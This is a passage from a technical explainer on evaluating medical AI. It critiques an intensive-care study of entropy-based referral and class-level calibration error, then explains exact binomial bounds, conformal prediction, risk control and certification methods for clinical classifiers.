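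Clinicians' impressions of their workload can differ from the time they spend. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 clinicians rated their mental workload lower with an AI assistant than without it, but the senior clinicians spent extra time checking and criticising its output. That checking may be what catches the errors, so a hospital should include it in the staffing plan and not count it as time saved.

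## An intensive-care study in which abstention lowered performance

Referral should leave a model with the cases it handles best. Lechuga López and colleagues tested this on intensive-care patients and found that the models often ranked patients less well on the cases they kept than on all cases together. The researchers attributed this drop to poor calibration. Their published results support part of their call for calibration-aware evaluation but suggest a different cause for the drop.

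### The data, the models and the drop

The patients were treated in intensive care units at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The study pairs records from MIMIC-IV, a public database of vital signs, laboratory results and other measurements over time, with chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. For each pair, a model estimates the probability of each of 25 conditions. In the 7,841 training examples, the conditions range in frequency from 6.29% (other upper respiratory disease) to 45.48% (fluid and electrolyte disorders).

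Two of the models use a single source, either the records or the X-ray, and the other three combine both. MedFuse processes each source with its own neural network and joins the results before making a prediction. DrFuse and MeTra combine the sources in more elaborate ways. Lechuga López and colleagues trained each model five times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy. For each condition, they referred the most uncertain patients first and recalculated AUROC for the remaining patients at every referral rate. The average of these values is the selective AUROC. They did the same with AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when most of the top-ranked patients have the condition. A random ranking has an AUPRC about equal to the prevalence, so AUPRC tends to fall when the condition becomes rarer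 among the remaining patients.

| Model | AUROC | Selective AUROC | AUPRC | Selective AUPRC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | 0.681 | 0.625 | 0.371 | 0.292 | 1.42% |
| X-ray only | 0.654 | 0.643 | 0.350 | 0.342 | 9.41% |
| DrFuse | 0.726 | 0.677 | 0.418 | 0.352 | 2.54% |
| MeTra | 0.707 | 0.661 | 0.399 | 0.333 | 2.32% |
| MedFuse | 0.739 | 0.705 | 0.449 | 0.396 | 2.08% |
| MedFuse with temperature scaling | 0.739 | 0.705 | 0.449 | 0.398 | 1.97% |
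| MedFuse with loss-upweighting | 0.742 | 0.764 | 0.447 | 0.532 | 4.88% |
| MedFuse with group-aware priors | 0.743 | 0.729 | 0.451 | 0.474 | 8.31% |

All five original models did worse on average with referral than without it. MedFuse's biggest drop was in acute cerebrovascular disease, which includes stroke. Its AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.560, close to chance, and its AUPRC fell from 0.432 to 0.075. A hospital that looked only at the AUROC without referral and the ECE of 0.88% for this condition would not have foreseen the drop.

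The averages also do not show that MedFuse's selective AUROC was higher than its ordinary AUROC for 10 of the 25 conditions and lower for the other 15. Its AUROC for respiratory failure, for example, rose from 0.817 to 0.872 with abstention.

### The explanation in the study

Lechuga López and colleagues calculated ECE separately for patients with and without each condition. MedFuse's averaged 49.2% for patients with the condition and 8.9% for those without it, a gap they call class-dependent miscalibration. They say the models are often uncertain when they are right and confident when they are wrong, especially about rare conditions, so referring the uncertain cases often removes correct predictions and keeps wrong ones.

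They support this with a rank correlation: the higher a condition's ECE among patients who had it, the lower its selective AUROC and AUPRC tended to be (p < 0.05 for both). The same pattern appeared in DrFuse and MeTra, which suggests that it doesn't depend on how a model combines its sources. ECE among patients without the condition was not clearly related to selective performance. Lechuga López and colleagues conclude that a high ECE in the rarer class is an "early warning" that referral will fail.

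The gap between the two classes persisted with every number of bins tested and with other measures. MedFuse's adaptive ECE was 66.1% for patients with the condition and 17.9% for those without. The Brier scores, multiplied by 100, were 49.6 and 6.3, respectively.

Lechuga López and colleagues also tried to repair the models. Temperature scaling changed almost nothing. Loss-upweighting, which makes errors on patients with a rare condition count for more during training, cut MedFuse's ECE among those patients from 49.2% to 8.4%. But the researchers describe the gains in selective performance as small and rarely statistically significant, and conclude that loss-upweighting doesn't make referral reliable.

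### A calibrated model would fail the same test

The study gives two definitions of class-level ECE. One formula groups patients by the model's answer, but the formula for calculating it from data groups them by their true label. Grouping by true label puts everyone with the condition in one group and everyone without it in the other, so a model gets zero error in both only if it predicts 100% for every patient in the first group and 0% for every patient in the second.

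A model that gives every patient a 6.29% risk of upper respiratory disease is perfectly calibrated if 6.29% of them have it. Its error is still 93.7% (100 − 6.29) among patients with the disease and 6.3% among those without it. The records-only model in the study had similar errors of 91.94% and 6.23%, with an overall ECE of 0.98%.

"Accuracy" within a bin could refer to either version of ECE described earlier, the one based on predicted risk or the one based on confidence in the answer. The two versions give the same result when every predicted risk is below 50%. For example, if a patient with the disease has a predicted risk of 8%, the first version compares 8% with 100%. The second compares 92% with 0%, because the model answered "no" with 92% confidence and was wrong. Both differences are 92 percentage points.

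The published results fit this reading. For the records-only model and upper respiratory disease, the fixed-bin and adaptive versions give the same class-level errors to two decimal places. The two versions differ for common conditions, and the values suggest that the fixed-bin version uses confidence and the adaptive version uses risk. The results don't fit grouping by the model's answer, because almost every patient would then be in the "no" group, and that group's error would be close to the overall 0.98%, not 6.23%.

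The Brier scores imply that about 5.4% of the test patients had the disease, a slightly lower share than in training. The model's average prediction was about 6.3%, and that difference accounts for nearly all of its 0.98% overall error.

Better models have the same problem. The equation used earlier to compare calibration between groups can be rearranged as

(1 − x)/y = (1 − μ)/μ

where μ is the prevalence, x is the average prediction for patients with the condition and y is the average for those without it. When grouped by true label, 1 − x and y are the two class-level errors. If a model's average prediction equals the prevalence, their ratio therefore depends only on the prevalence, however well the model discriminates. At 6.29%, the error among patients with the disease must be 14.9 times the error among the others. At 45.48%, it must be 1.2 times as large. With the training prevalences,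 the adaptive errors of the records-only model match this ratio to within 3% for 24 of the 25 conditions, and to within about 7% for cerebrovascular disease.

The other checks also group patients by true label, so they couldn't have revealed the problem. The constant forecast of 6.29% would have a Brier score of 87.8 among patients with the disease and 0.4 among the rest. The records-only model scored 84.8 and 0.6.

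Forecasters have faced this problem before. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that even the best available forecasts can look bad if people judge them only when an extreme event has happened. It finds that grouping cases by the forecast does not cause this problem. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that judging forecasters only on extreme events encourages them to exaggerate the probability of such events. A hospital that set a limit on ECE among patients with a rare disease would give developers the same incentive.

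### Why entropy refers the highest-risk patients

Entropy is highest at a predicted risk of 50%. If all of a model's predictions are below 50%, the model is most uncertain about the patients with the highest predicted risk, so referral removes them first.

Suppose a calibrated model gives 700 patients a 2% risk of a rare condition, 200 an 8% risk, and 100 a 40% risk. In all, 70 of the 1,000 patients have the condition. Since every risk is below 50%, the model's answer is always "no".

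| Groups referred | Answer rate | AUROC | AUPRC | Error rate | Patients wrongly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.82 | 0.29 | 7.0% | 70 |
| 40% risk | 90% | 0.66 | 0.06 | 3.3% | 30 |
| 40% and 8% risk | 70% | 0.50 | 0.02 | 2.0% | 14 |

AUROC and AUPRC fall sharply, much as they did for cerebrovascular disease, even though every probability is correct. As in the earlier sepsis example, the remaining patients have similar risks, so the model has little left to rank. Meanwhile, the error rate falls, and clinicians see the patients most likely to be ill.

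Whether referral has failed depends on what the model is used for. If it is used to clear patients who don't need further tests, it now does this more safely. If it is used to alert staff to possible strokes, it has stopped giving alerts and is referring the patients it was supposed to identify back to staff. Selective AUROC and AUPRC capture the second problem but can't show whether the error rate fell.

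The pattern across conditions supports this explanation. MedFuse's selective AUROC was higher than its ordinary AUROC for all nine conditions with a prevalence above 23% and lower for 15 of the 16 rarer ones. The exception was conduction disorders, which affect the heart's electrical system and had a prevalence of 10.79%.

This explanation also fits the exception. The class-level figures imply that the records-only model gave patients with a conduction disorder an average risk of 13% and hardly ever predicted a risk above 50%. With referral, its AUROC fell from 0.627 to 0.558. MedFuse also had the X-rays, which can show pacemakers. It gave these patients an average risk of 46%, with some predictions above 50%, and its AUROC rose slightly with referral, from 0.824 to 0.826. The disorder was equally rare for both models, but MedFuse's predictions for some high-risk patients were confident enough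 that those patients were not referred.

The records-only model appears to have made almost no predictions above 50% for ten conditions, and its selective AUROC was below its ordinary AUROC for all ten. MedFuse did predict some risks above 50% for cerebrovascular disease, so it didn't refer patients strictly from highest risk to lowest. But a patient with a predicted risk of 80% has the same entropy as one at 20%, so the model refers both before anyone below 20%. The average predicted risk for patients without the disease was only about 5%.

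This also explains the rank correlation without any miscalibration. When a condition is rare and hard to predict, even patients who have it get low predicted risks. That raises their class-level ECE and also means that referral by entropy removes the highest-risk patients early. By contrast, the five conditions for which MedFuse had the lowest overall ECE all lost AUROC with referral, while the four with the highest all gained. Overall ECE tends to be lower for rare conditions, where most predictions are close to zero, so this pattern doesn't mean that poor calibration helps.

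Miscalibration may still contribute to the drop in performance. Few patients are high-risk, so overall ECE can hide large errors in their predictions. If 3% of patients had a predicted risk of 60% and a true risk of 40%, the error would add only 0.6 percentage points to ECE. A calibration curve for each condition would show whether such errors exist, provided enough patients had high predicted risks.

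### Better referral with worse probabilities

The attempted repairs provide the best evidence against the study's explanation. Temperature scaling slightly improved overall ECE but left selective AUROC at 0.705, as expected, because it doesn't change the order in which cases are referred when the outcome is yes-or-no. The two repairs that improved selective performance, loss-upweighting and group-aware priors, made overall ECE worse.

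Loss-upweighting raised MedFuse's selective AUPRC from 0.396 to 0.532. The number of conditions for which selective AUPRC was higher than ordinary AUPRC rose from 10 to all 25. For cerebrovascular disease, selective AUROC rose from 0.560 to 0.872 and selective AUPRC from 0.075 to 0.491, while ordinary AUROC and AUPRC barely changed.

But the probabilities were now much too high. The class-level figures imply that the average predicted risk of cerebrovascular disease rose from about 8%, which was roughly correct, to about 24%. Across all conditions, adaptive ECE rose from 2.9% to 20.3%. The Brier score rose from 13.5 to 19.7, which is worse than the score of about 15.7 from always predicting each condition's prevalence.

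Fixed-bin ECE rose only from 2.08% to 4.88%, probably because opposite errors cancelled out within bins. If ECE compares confidence with accuracy, a "no" based on a 20% predicted risk and a "yes" based on an 80% predicted risk fall into the same bin, since the model is 80% confident in both. When predicted risks are too high, the model is underconfident in the "no" and overconfident in the "yes".

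Inflating the risks helps referral because it changes which patients are close to 50%. Suppose upweighting multiplies every patient's odds by ten. In the example, the risks of 2%, 8% and 40% become about 17%, 47% and 87%. Predictions for the middle group are now the most uncertain, so those patients are referred first. Among the other 800 patients, AUROC is 0.83 and AUPRC is 0.31, both slightly higher than without referral.

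A hospital can get this benefit without distorting the probabilities by keeping the calibrated risks and referring patients close to its decision threshold instead of those close to 50%. With a threshold of 10%, it would refer the 8% group, clear the 2% group and act on the 40% group. The model would wrongly clear 14 of the 800 patients it handled and wrongly flag 60, which is reasonable if a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Referring patients near 50% makes sense only if the two mistakes are equally bad.

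Other researchers have designed referral rules for this situation. Pugnana and Ruggieri (2022), in *AUC-based Selective Classification*, prove that withholding predictions within a certain range of scores can't lower AUROC in the sample used to set the range. The upper limit of the range depends on the model's AUROC and the prevalence. For MedFuse and cerebrovascular disease, that limit would be at about the 79th percentile of predicted risk, so the model would still make predictions for the fifth of patients with the highest predicted risks. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) instead sets separate limits on the shares of patients with and without the condition that a system may refer. That would suit a hospital that can't agree on the relative harm of false positives and false negatives but doesn't want the system to refer most stroke patients.

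Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout (2026) found a similar drop in a related paper on predicting death in hospital, *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Deterioration Risk Prediction with Multimodal Data*. MedFuse's AUROC fell from 0.819 to 0.659 with referral. Their new method, MedCertAIn, trains a model to be uncertain about corrupted records and about X-rays that match a patient's other data poorly. Its AUROC rose from 0.835 to 0.857 with referral. They report that calibration scores were similar across the models, so calibration, at least as they measured it, doesn't explain the difference. The result shows that referral by entropy can work on this kind of data if training changes which patients the model is uncertain about.

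### Which part of the recommendation holds

Lechuga López and colleagues are right that evaluators should test referral directly and separately for each condition. A good AUROC or a low ECE doesn't show how a model will perform once it starts referring cases, and an average over 25 conditions can hide a collapse in performance on one of them. A developer who plans to use referral as a safeguard should have to report these results before deployment.

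Evaluators should report results at answer rates a hospital might use. The mortality paper's selective AUROC is an average over referral rates from 0% to 99%, and at 99% only about 12 of the 1,242 test patients remain. Lechuga López and colleagues note that their measures collapse at extreme referral rates, when very few patients with the condition may be left. Evaluators should also report the predicted risks of the referred patients, along with the error rate and the number of patients wrongly cleared. For cerebrovascular disease, those risks would show whether the model was abstaining on likely stroke patients.

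ECE grouped by true label should not be part of the requirement. It would lead evaluators to reject well-calibrated models for rare diseases and accept models that exaggerate risk. To check calibration where a rare disease is most likely, evaluators should group patients by predicted risk and look at the upper end of the curve. The study is therefore a good reason to add a test of the referral rule to the calibration tests described earlier, but no reason to replace them.

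Lechuga López and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single intensive-care dataset, tested the models on past patients from the same source as the training data, and did not study how clinicians would work with the referrals. They call for prospective tests and tests on different populations. They present the findings as specific to this task and say their experiments do not establish why combining data sources would cause miscalibration. The data are available to researchers who sign a use agreement, and the code is public, so others could test the entropy explanation by leaving MedFuse's probabilities unchanged and referring patients whose probabilities are near a clinical threshold instead of near 50%.

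## Turning test results into a statistical guarantee

Most of the results described so far are averages over test patients, and the true error rate among future patients may be higher. Statisticians have several methods for calculating how much higher it could plausibly be. Some apply to the particular system a hospital is about to use, and others only to the average over such systems.

### An exact bound on one error rate

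Suppose a hospital wants to show that a model misses fewer than 1% of strokes. It fixes the model and its decision threshold, runs the model on the records of 100 stroke patients, and finds no misses. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of this clean result would be 0.99^100, or 37%, so the test is weak evidence. The hospital needs enough patients to push that chance down to, say, 5%. Let δ be the error limit and η the acceptable chance of passing a model that doesn't meet it. If the model makes no errors, the test needs

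n = ln(η) / ln(1 − δ)

cases, rounded up. For a limit of 1% and 95% confidence (η = 5%), that is 299 cases. For a limit of 5%, it is 59.

Only cases in which the error could occur count towards the total, so a test for missed strokes counts only patients who had a stroke. If 2% of scanned patients have had a stroke, the hospital needs about 15,000 scanned patients to find 299 strokes.

When errors do occur, the upper bound is the highest true error rate that would still have at least a 5% chance of producing that few errors. Statisticians call this the exact binomial, or Clopper–Pearson, bound. For the 1% limit, one error raises the requirement from 299 cases to 473, and two raise it to 628. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, recommend the exact bound whenever each case is simply right or wrong, because more general bounds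 are looser. The simplest of these, Hoeffding's inequality, adds √(ln(1/η)/(2n)) to the measured error rate. After 299 cases without an error, it shows only that the true rate is below 7.1%.

A test with the minimum number of cases will fail many good models. A model that misses 0.5% of strokes is well within the limit, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 cases without a miss. The hospital should therefore choose the number of cases based on the error rate it expects, not on a perfect score. In the earlier example of a written specification, 3% of untreated patients had the disease and the hospital set the limit at 5%. For the model to have an 80% chance of passing at 95% confidence, that test needs roughly 630 untreated patients.

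### Several thresholds or groups

Suppose a developer tries 20 thresholds, all with a true error rate just above the limit. Each has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%. The real chance is lower because thresholds tested on the same patients tend to pass or fail together. But a developer who tries 20 and reports the one that passed can no longer claim 95% confidence.

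The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides η by the number of tests. With 10 thresholds, η becomes 0.5% for each, and the 1% limit requires 528 cases without an error. With 100 thresholds, it requires 757, so adding thresholds requires fairly few extra cases. Adding groups of patients requires many more, because each group needs its own cases. A developer who makes the claim for all patients together and for five separate groups runs six tests and needs 477 cases in each group, or 2,385 in total.

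*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to test many thresholds without a correction for multiple testing. Before looking at the calibration data, the developer puts the thresholds in order, starting with the one most likely to be safe. The developer then tests each in turn at the full level η and stops at the first failure. This procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the order passes, and the chance of that is at most η. Referral limits have a natural order, since a stricter limit usually leaves fewer errors. A badly chosen order may stop the procedure too early, but the guarantee still holds.

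### Split conformal prediction, step by step

A system that lists possible diagnoses needs a rule for how long to make the list. Split conformal prediction, the most widely used version of the method, derives this rule from a calibration set. Suppose a developer has a calibration set of 10 labelled images of bowel tissue that the model didn't see during training, and wants the list to include the correct diagnosis 90% of the time.

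For each image, the developer takes the probability that the model gave to the correct tissue type and subtracts it from 1. A high score means that the model was badly wrong. In order, the 10 scores are:

0.05, 0.09, 0.12, 0.16, 0.21, 0.28, 0.34, 0.42, 0.59, 0.73

The threshold is the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of calibration cases and α is the permitted error rate. Here 11 × 0.9 = 9.9, so the threshold is the tenth score, 0.73. For a new image, the set contains every tissue type with a score of 0.73 or less, meaning a probability of at least 27%. If the model gives 55% to normal mucosa, 30% to stroma and 15% to muscle, the set contains normal mucosa and stroma.

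The guarantee follows from a simple argument about ranks. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 10, its true type is equally likely to have the lowest score of the 11, the highest, or any rank between. The set omits the true type only if its score is the highest, which has a probability of 1/11, so set coverage is 10/11, or 90.9%. In general, if no two scores are equal,

1 − α ≤ Pr(the set contains the true diagnosis) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

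This is the marginal guarantee. The lower limit holds even if some scores are tied. It requires only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

The coverage guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* points out that random scores would also give sets with the promised coverage, but these would be random collections of diagnoses. The choice of score also affects which patients get reliable sets. The score in the example produces the smallest sets on average, but it tends to give too little coverage for hard cases and too much for easy ones. An alternative, adaptive prediction sets, corrects for this by adding diagnoses, from most to least probable, until their combined probability passes a threshold.

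A 90% target requires at least 9 calibration cases, a 95% target 19, and a 99% target 99. With fewer, the required rank is higher than the number of scores, and the only valid set contains every diagnosis.

### Why the guarantee averages over calibration sets

The 90.9% figure combines two sources of chance: which new patient arrives and which 10 images the developer used for calibration. But a hospital usually calibrates a system once and then applies the same threshold to thousands of patients. If that calibration set was unlucky, coverage stays low for all of them.

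This happened in the bowel-tissue experiment mentioned earlier. Kladny and colleagues aimed for 90% coverage, and average coverage was above that target, but 19% of the 10-image calibration sets gave less than 85%. With 200 images in each calibration set, the shortfall disappeared.

The 19% follows from the method itself and has little to do with bowel tissue. With 10 cases, the threshold is the highest of the 10 scores. Coverage is below 85% only when all 10 scores come from the lowest 85% of scores in the population, and the chance of that is 0.85^10, or 0.197. The binomial distribution gives the corresponding figures for larger calibration sets, assuming that no scores are equal:

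| Calibration cases | Rank of the threshold | Chance of coverage below 85% | Chance of coverage below 90% | Minimum coverage, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10th | 19.7% | 35% | 74% |
| 50 | 46th | 11.2% | 43% | 83% |
| 200 | 181st | 1.5% | 47% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 901st | under 0.01% | 48% | 88% |

More calibration cases make large shortfalls rare, but coverage can still fall slightly below the target. Even with 1,000 cases, almost half of all calibration sets give less than 90% coverage, because the method is designed to give 90% on average, not as a minimum.

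Kladny and colleagues argue that the marginal guarantee in effect assumes a fresh calibration set before each round of use, which they consider infeasible in a clinic. They point to a stronger guarantee, from Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012), that applies to the one calibration set a developer has. The last column of the table is calculated from this guarantee, which is closely related to the exact bound for an ordinary held-out test. A developer can also use it to choose the threshold. To be 95% confident of at least 90% coverage with 200 cases, the developer sets the threshold at the 188th score instead of the 181st, which makes the sets somewhat larger. This claim requires at least 29 calibration cases, by the same formula that gave 299.

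Kladny and colleagues say this stronger guarantee is meaningful only with very large calibration sets. That seems too pessimistic for a 90% target, where 200 cases are enough and the threshold moves by only seven ranks. The criticism is fairer for a 99% target, which requires at least 299 cases, or for a rare disease with few labelled examples.

### Classes, groups and individual patients

A high-confidence guarantee for one calibration set is still an average over patients, so coverage can be poor in one group, as in the earlier example of a common and a rare disease. Vovk addresses this by setting a separate threshold for each group using only that group's calibration cases. The marginal guarantee then holds within each group.

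The groups can also be the diagnoses themselves. For each possible diagnosis, the method then compares the new patient's score with the scores of calibration patients who had that diagnosis. With a 90% target, the sets would omit stroke for at most 10% of stroke patients on average, however rare strokes are. But each diagnosis needs enough calibration cases, because every patient's set would include any diagnosis that had eight or fewer.

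Doctors and patients would prefer a guarantee for the individual, but no method can provide one without making assumptions about the data or giving useless answers. Vovk's version of the theorem shows that a method guaranteeing 90% coverage for every possible patient must include each possible diagnosis with a probability of at least 90%. With nine tissue types, the sets would contain at least 8.1 on average. For a numerical outcome such as blood pressure, the range would usually be infinitely wide. This is because detailed records are almost never identical, so the calibration set contains nobody exactly like the new patient, and without assumptions, even very similar patients are no evidence about this one. The theorem doesn't apply to a model with only three yes-or-no inputs, since there are only eight kinds of patient and a large calibration set could include many of each.

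In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) asked whether a method could meet a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of patients, including subgroups nobody has thought to check. A crude way is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Then only 0.5% of patients get a wrong range, and even if they all belong to one subgroup with 10% of the patients, its error rate is 5%. They proved that no method can do much better. They found more useful guarantees for restricted collections of subgroups, such as groups of similar patients, but richer collections require wider ranges. A hospital therefore has to specify in advance which subgroups it cares about.

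The same obstacle affects probabilities. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for the average outcome among patients with given characteristics. For a yes-or-no outcome, that average is the patient's risk.

Published papers sometimes claim more than this limit allows. *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (Zhang, 2026) used 437 calibration cases and describes the result as "coverage guarantees on individual risk estimates", although its theorem covers only the average over patients. The blog post *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (Jessica, 2024) suggests adding misreadings of conformal prediction to the existing catalogues of misread P values and confidence intervals.

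### Controlling other kinds of error

Omitting some diagnoses from a list is more serious than omitting others. In a brain scan example, Bates and colleagues assign a loss of 100 to a set that omits a stroke and 0.1 to one that omits "normal". Their method, risk-controlling prediction sets, limits the average loss. It calculates an upper confidence bound on the average loss at every threshold, then chooses the smallest sets for which the bound is below the limit, both at that threshold and at every threshold that gives larger sets. The method doesn't need a Bonferroni correction because adding diagnoses to a set can't increase its loss. The developer can then say with, for example, 95% confidence that this system's true average loss is within the limit.

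Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a less demanding method for the same kind of cost. If costs lie between 0 and 1 and their average on the calibration set is R, the method accepts a threshold when

(nR + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

This amounts to adding one imaginary case with the worst possible outcome. If there are no errors, a limit of 1% takes 99 cases, compared with 299 for 95% confidence. The method needs fewer cases because its guarantee is weaker. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that the guarantee is an average over both the calibration data and the new case, like the marginal guarantee for prediction sets.

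The 2022 paper tested the method on images of gut polyps, aiming to miss at most 10% of each polyp's pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 1,000 calibration images, the average miss rate was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, about 45% of the splits would have exceeded 10%. Some of that variation arose because each split's miss rate was measured on only 781 images, so the true rates probably varied less.

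Both methods assume that a more cautious setting never increases the loss. The error rate on answered cases can break this assumption, as in the earlier example where it rose from 30% to 40% in a minority group when the system referred more patients. Without the assumption, the average loss under conformal risk control can be close to the maximum, whatever the target. A developer can restore the guarantee by replacing each loss with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one, but this makes the system far too cautious unless the original losses nearly satisfied the assumption. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof's underlying requirement is stability, meaning that removing one case hardly affects the choice of threshold. This could extend the method to more kinds of error.

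Learn-then-test, the method from the 2021 paper, does not need this assumption. It tests each threshold separately, with a Bonferroni correction or in a fixed order, so it works for any error measure that has a valid test. The guarantee covers every threshold that passes, so a developer can choose the one with the highest answer rate without weakening the guarantee. If no threshold passes, the method returns none.

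| Method | What it limits | Type of guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial bound | Error rate of one fixed rule | High confidence |
| Split conformal prediction | Sets that omit the true diagnosis | Average over calibration sets |
| Split conformal prediction with a stricter rank | Sets that omit the true diagnosis | High confidence |
| Risk-controlling prediction sets | Costs that can't rise as sets grow | High confidence |
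| Conformal risk control | Costs that can't rise as sets grow | Average over calibration sets |
| Learn-then-test | Any error measure with a valid test | High confidence |

A hospital that calibrates once should ask for a guarantee that holds with high confidence, because an average guarantee still allows its error rate to exceed the target if its calibration set happens to be unrepresentative. An average guarantee is more suitable for a developer who recalibrates the same product at hundreds of hospitals and wants to control the overall error rate.

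### Conformal triage

The limits in the grey-zone method described earlier were set and tested on the same mammograms. Learn-then-test can correct for this reuse. In *Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment*, Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues used learn-then-test to sort head CT scans at Massachusetts General Hospital into high-risk, low-risk and uncertain groups. They aimed to guarantee the positive predictive value (PPV) in the high-risk group and the negative predictive value (NPV) in the low-risk group.

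The triage system was calibrated on 3,000 scans, with targets of 90% for PPV and 95% for NPV. A single cut-off with an NPV of 95% would have produced 233 false positives, 45% of the scans it flagged, while the triage system produced 8. The paper reports that the triage system left 14% of scans in the uncertain group, although the detailed results list about 5% for the same targets.

On a second set of 827 scans, the system met its PPV target but missed its NPV target, with an NPV of about 89%. A neuroradiologist with over 30 years of experience had labelled these scans, whereas the calibration labels came from routine radiology reports, which miss some abnormalities. The guarantee therefore covered only agreement with the reports. No statistical method can correct for these missed abnormalities, so a hospital should check the quality of its calibration labels before relying on the bound.

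*Act or Defer*, a later project, combines the two approaches. It selects patients for immediate action while limiting the share of false positives among them, and gives prediction sets for the others.

### A study that certifies, reports or refuses

*Certify, Report, or Refuse* (Li and Yu, 2026) applies exact bounds to the actions a system recommends. A system may include melanoma in its prediction set and still send the patient to routine follow-up. Li and Yu therefore measure severe-action errors, the share of patients with a severe condition for whom the system recommends a harmful action.

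The study used chest X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs. Five clinicians chose the possible actions, decided which were harmful and gave each action a penalty. For melanoma, the penalty is 10 for routine follow-up, 4 for referral to a dermatologist, 1 for a biopsy and 0 for an urgent specialist appointment.

The method starts with the probabilities from a finished classifier. An existing technique, risk-optimal conformal prediction, uses such probabilities to choose a prediction set and an action with a low worst-case loss. Li and Yu add a penalty for harmful actions, and this penalty grows with the predicted probability of a severe condition. They varied the penalty and the weight on set coverage to generate 2,394 candidate policies for the X-rays, 336 for the skin images and 126 for the retinal photographs.

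The method divides the calibration data into three parts, one for building the candidate policies, one for testing set coverage and one for testing severe-action errors. Each test uses an exact binomial bound, with a Bonferroni correction across all policies and claims, so the chance of any false certificate is at most 5%. If a policy passes both tests, the method certifies it. Otherwise, it reports a policy labeled as having weaker evidence. It makes no claim about a subgroup that fails its own test.

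| | Chest X-rays | Skin images | Retinal photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe-action errors, existing technique | 4.68% | 1.84% | 0% |
| Severe-action errors, new method | 0.54% | 0.66% | 0% |
| Average cost, existing technique | 0.391 | 1.478 | 1.514 |
| Average cost, new method | 1.181 | 1.530 | 1.705 |
| Average cost, same safe action for everyone | 2.935 | 1.249 | 1.415 |
| Certified at a 5% limit | Yes | Yes | No |
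| Certified at a 1% limit | No | No | No |
| Severe cases available for the error test | 366 | 344 | 65 |
| Severe cases required at 1%, with no errors | 1,233 | 1,015 | 918 |

The error rates and costs are averages over ten random divisions of the calibration data, and the last four rows come from one division.

The X-ray policy that Li and Yu selected at the 1% limit made 2 errors in the 366 severe cases used for the test, a rate of 0.55%. The policy would pass conformal risk control, because (2 + 1)/(366 + 1) is 0.82%, so Li and Yu's method gives it an "expected-risk" label, which they treat as descriptive. But the exact upper bound on the error rate, after correction, is 4.69%, so the result does not guarantee that the policy meets the 1% limit.

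The requirement of 1,233 cases depends partly on the number of policies. Li and Yu run five tests on each policy, or 11,970 in total: set coverage, errors among all severe cases, and errors in each of three severe conditions. With a single policy, the requirement would fall to 459 cases, which is still more than 366. Even testing one claim about one policy would require 628 cases if there were 2 errors, so 366 would have been too few for a certificate at 1% even without the correction for multiple tests.

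The claim for squamous-cell carcinoma, a skin cancer with only 42 test cases, would also have been refused without the correction. The system made no errors on those cases, but the upper bound was 6.9% before correction and 21.6% after, both above the 5% limit. The certificate for the skin images as a whole was therefore valid but provided little information about this cancer. Melanoma made up the other 302 severe cases, and the claim for melanoma passed at 5%, with an upper bound of 4.88%.

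The correction did matter for the retinal photographs. With no errors in 65 cases, the upper bound on the error rate was 13.2% after allowing for 126 policies and several claims. If a hospital had fixed one policy in advance and made only one claim, about severe errors, the bound would have been 4.5%, low enough to meet a 5% limit.

Li and Yu's results support their certification procedure more than they support their new penalty. In the skin and retinal data, giving everyone the same safe action produced no severe-action errors and had a lower cost than the new method. The policy that received the 5% certificate for skin images didn't use the penalty. The sets were also large, averaging 6.2 of the 8 possible skin diagnoses. The new method offered a clear compromise only for the X-rays, where it made far fewer severe errors than the existing technique at less than half the cost of always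 taking the safe action.

The penalties also strongly affect what the system does. When Li and Yu halved the penalties for harmful actions on the X-rays, severe-action errors rose to about 3%. When they added referral to a clinician with a low enough penalty, the system referred every patient, which a certificate for severe-action errors would not reveal.

Li and Yu tested recommendations against past diagnoses, so their certificates don't cover what clinicians would do or how patients would fare. The certificates also apply only to the mix of conditions in the calibration data, and a change in that mix or in hospital practice would require a new test.

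A developer who can't collect more cases might try to reduce the number needed by choosing a few promising policies before the final test. Li and Yu tried this for the X-rays, using only the data on which they had built the policies. The policy that looked best on that data made 4 errors in the 366 test cases, twice as many as the policy they had selected from all 2,394 policies.

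## Testing the guarantee at another hospital or in another population

All the bounds in the previous section assume that the test cases and future patients come from the same source. If a hospital finds no missed strokes in 299 cases, the result applies to that hospital's stroke patients and scanners. Another hospital may have older patients or different equipment, so the result may be a poor guide to how the model would perform there. Calibration curves and curves of error against answer rate have the same limitation.

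### Three kinds of change

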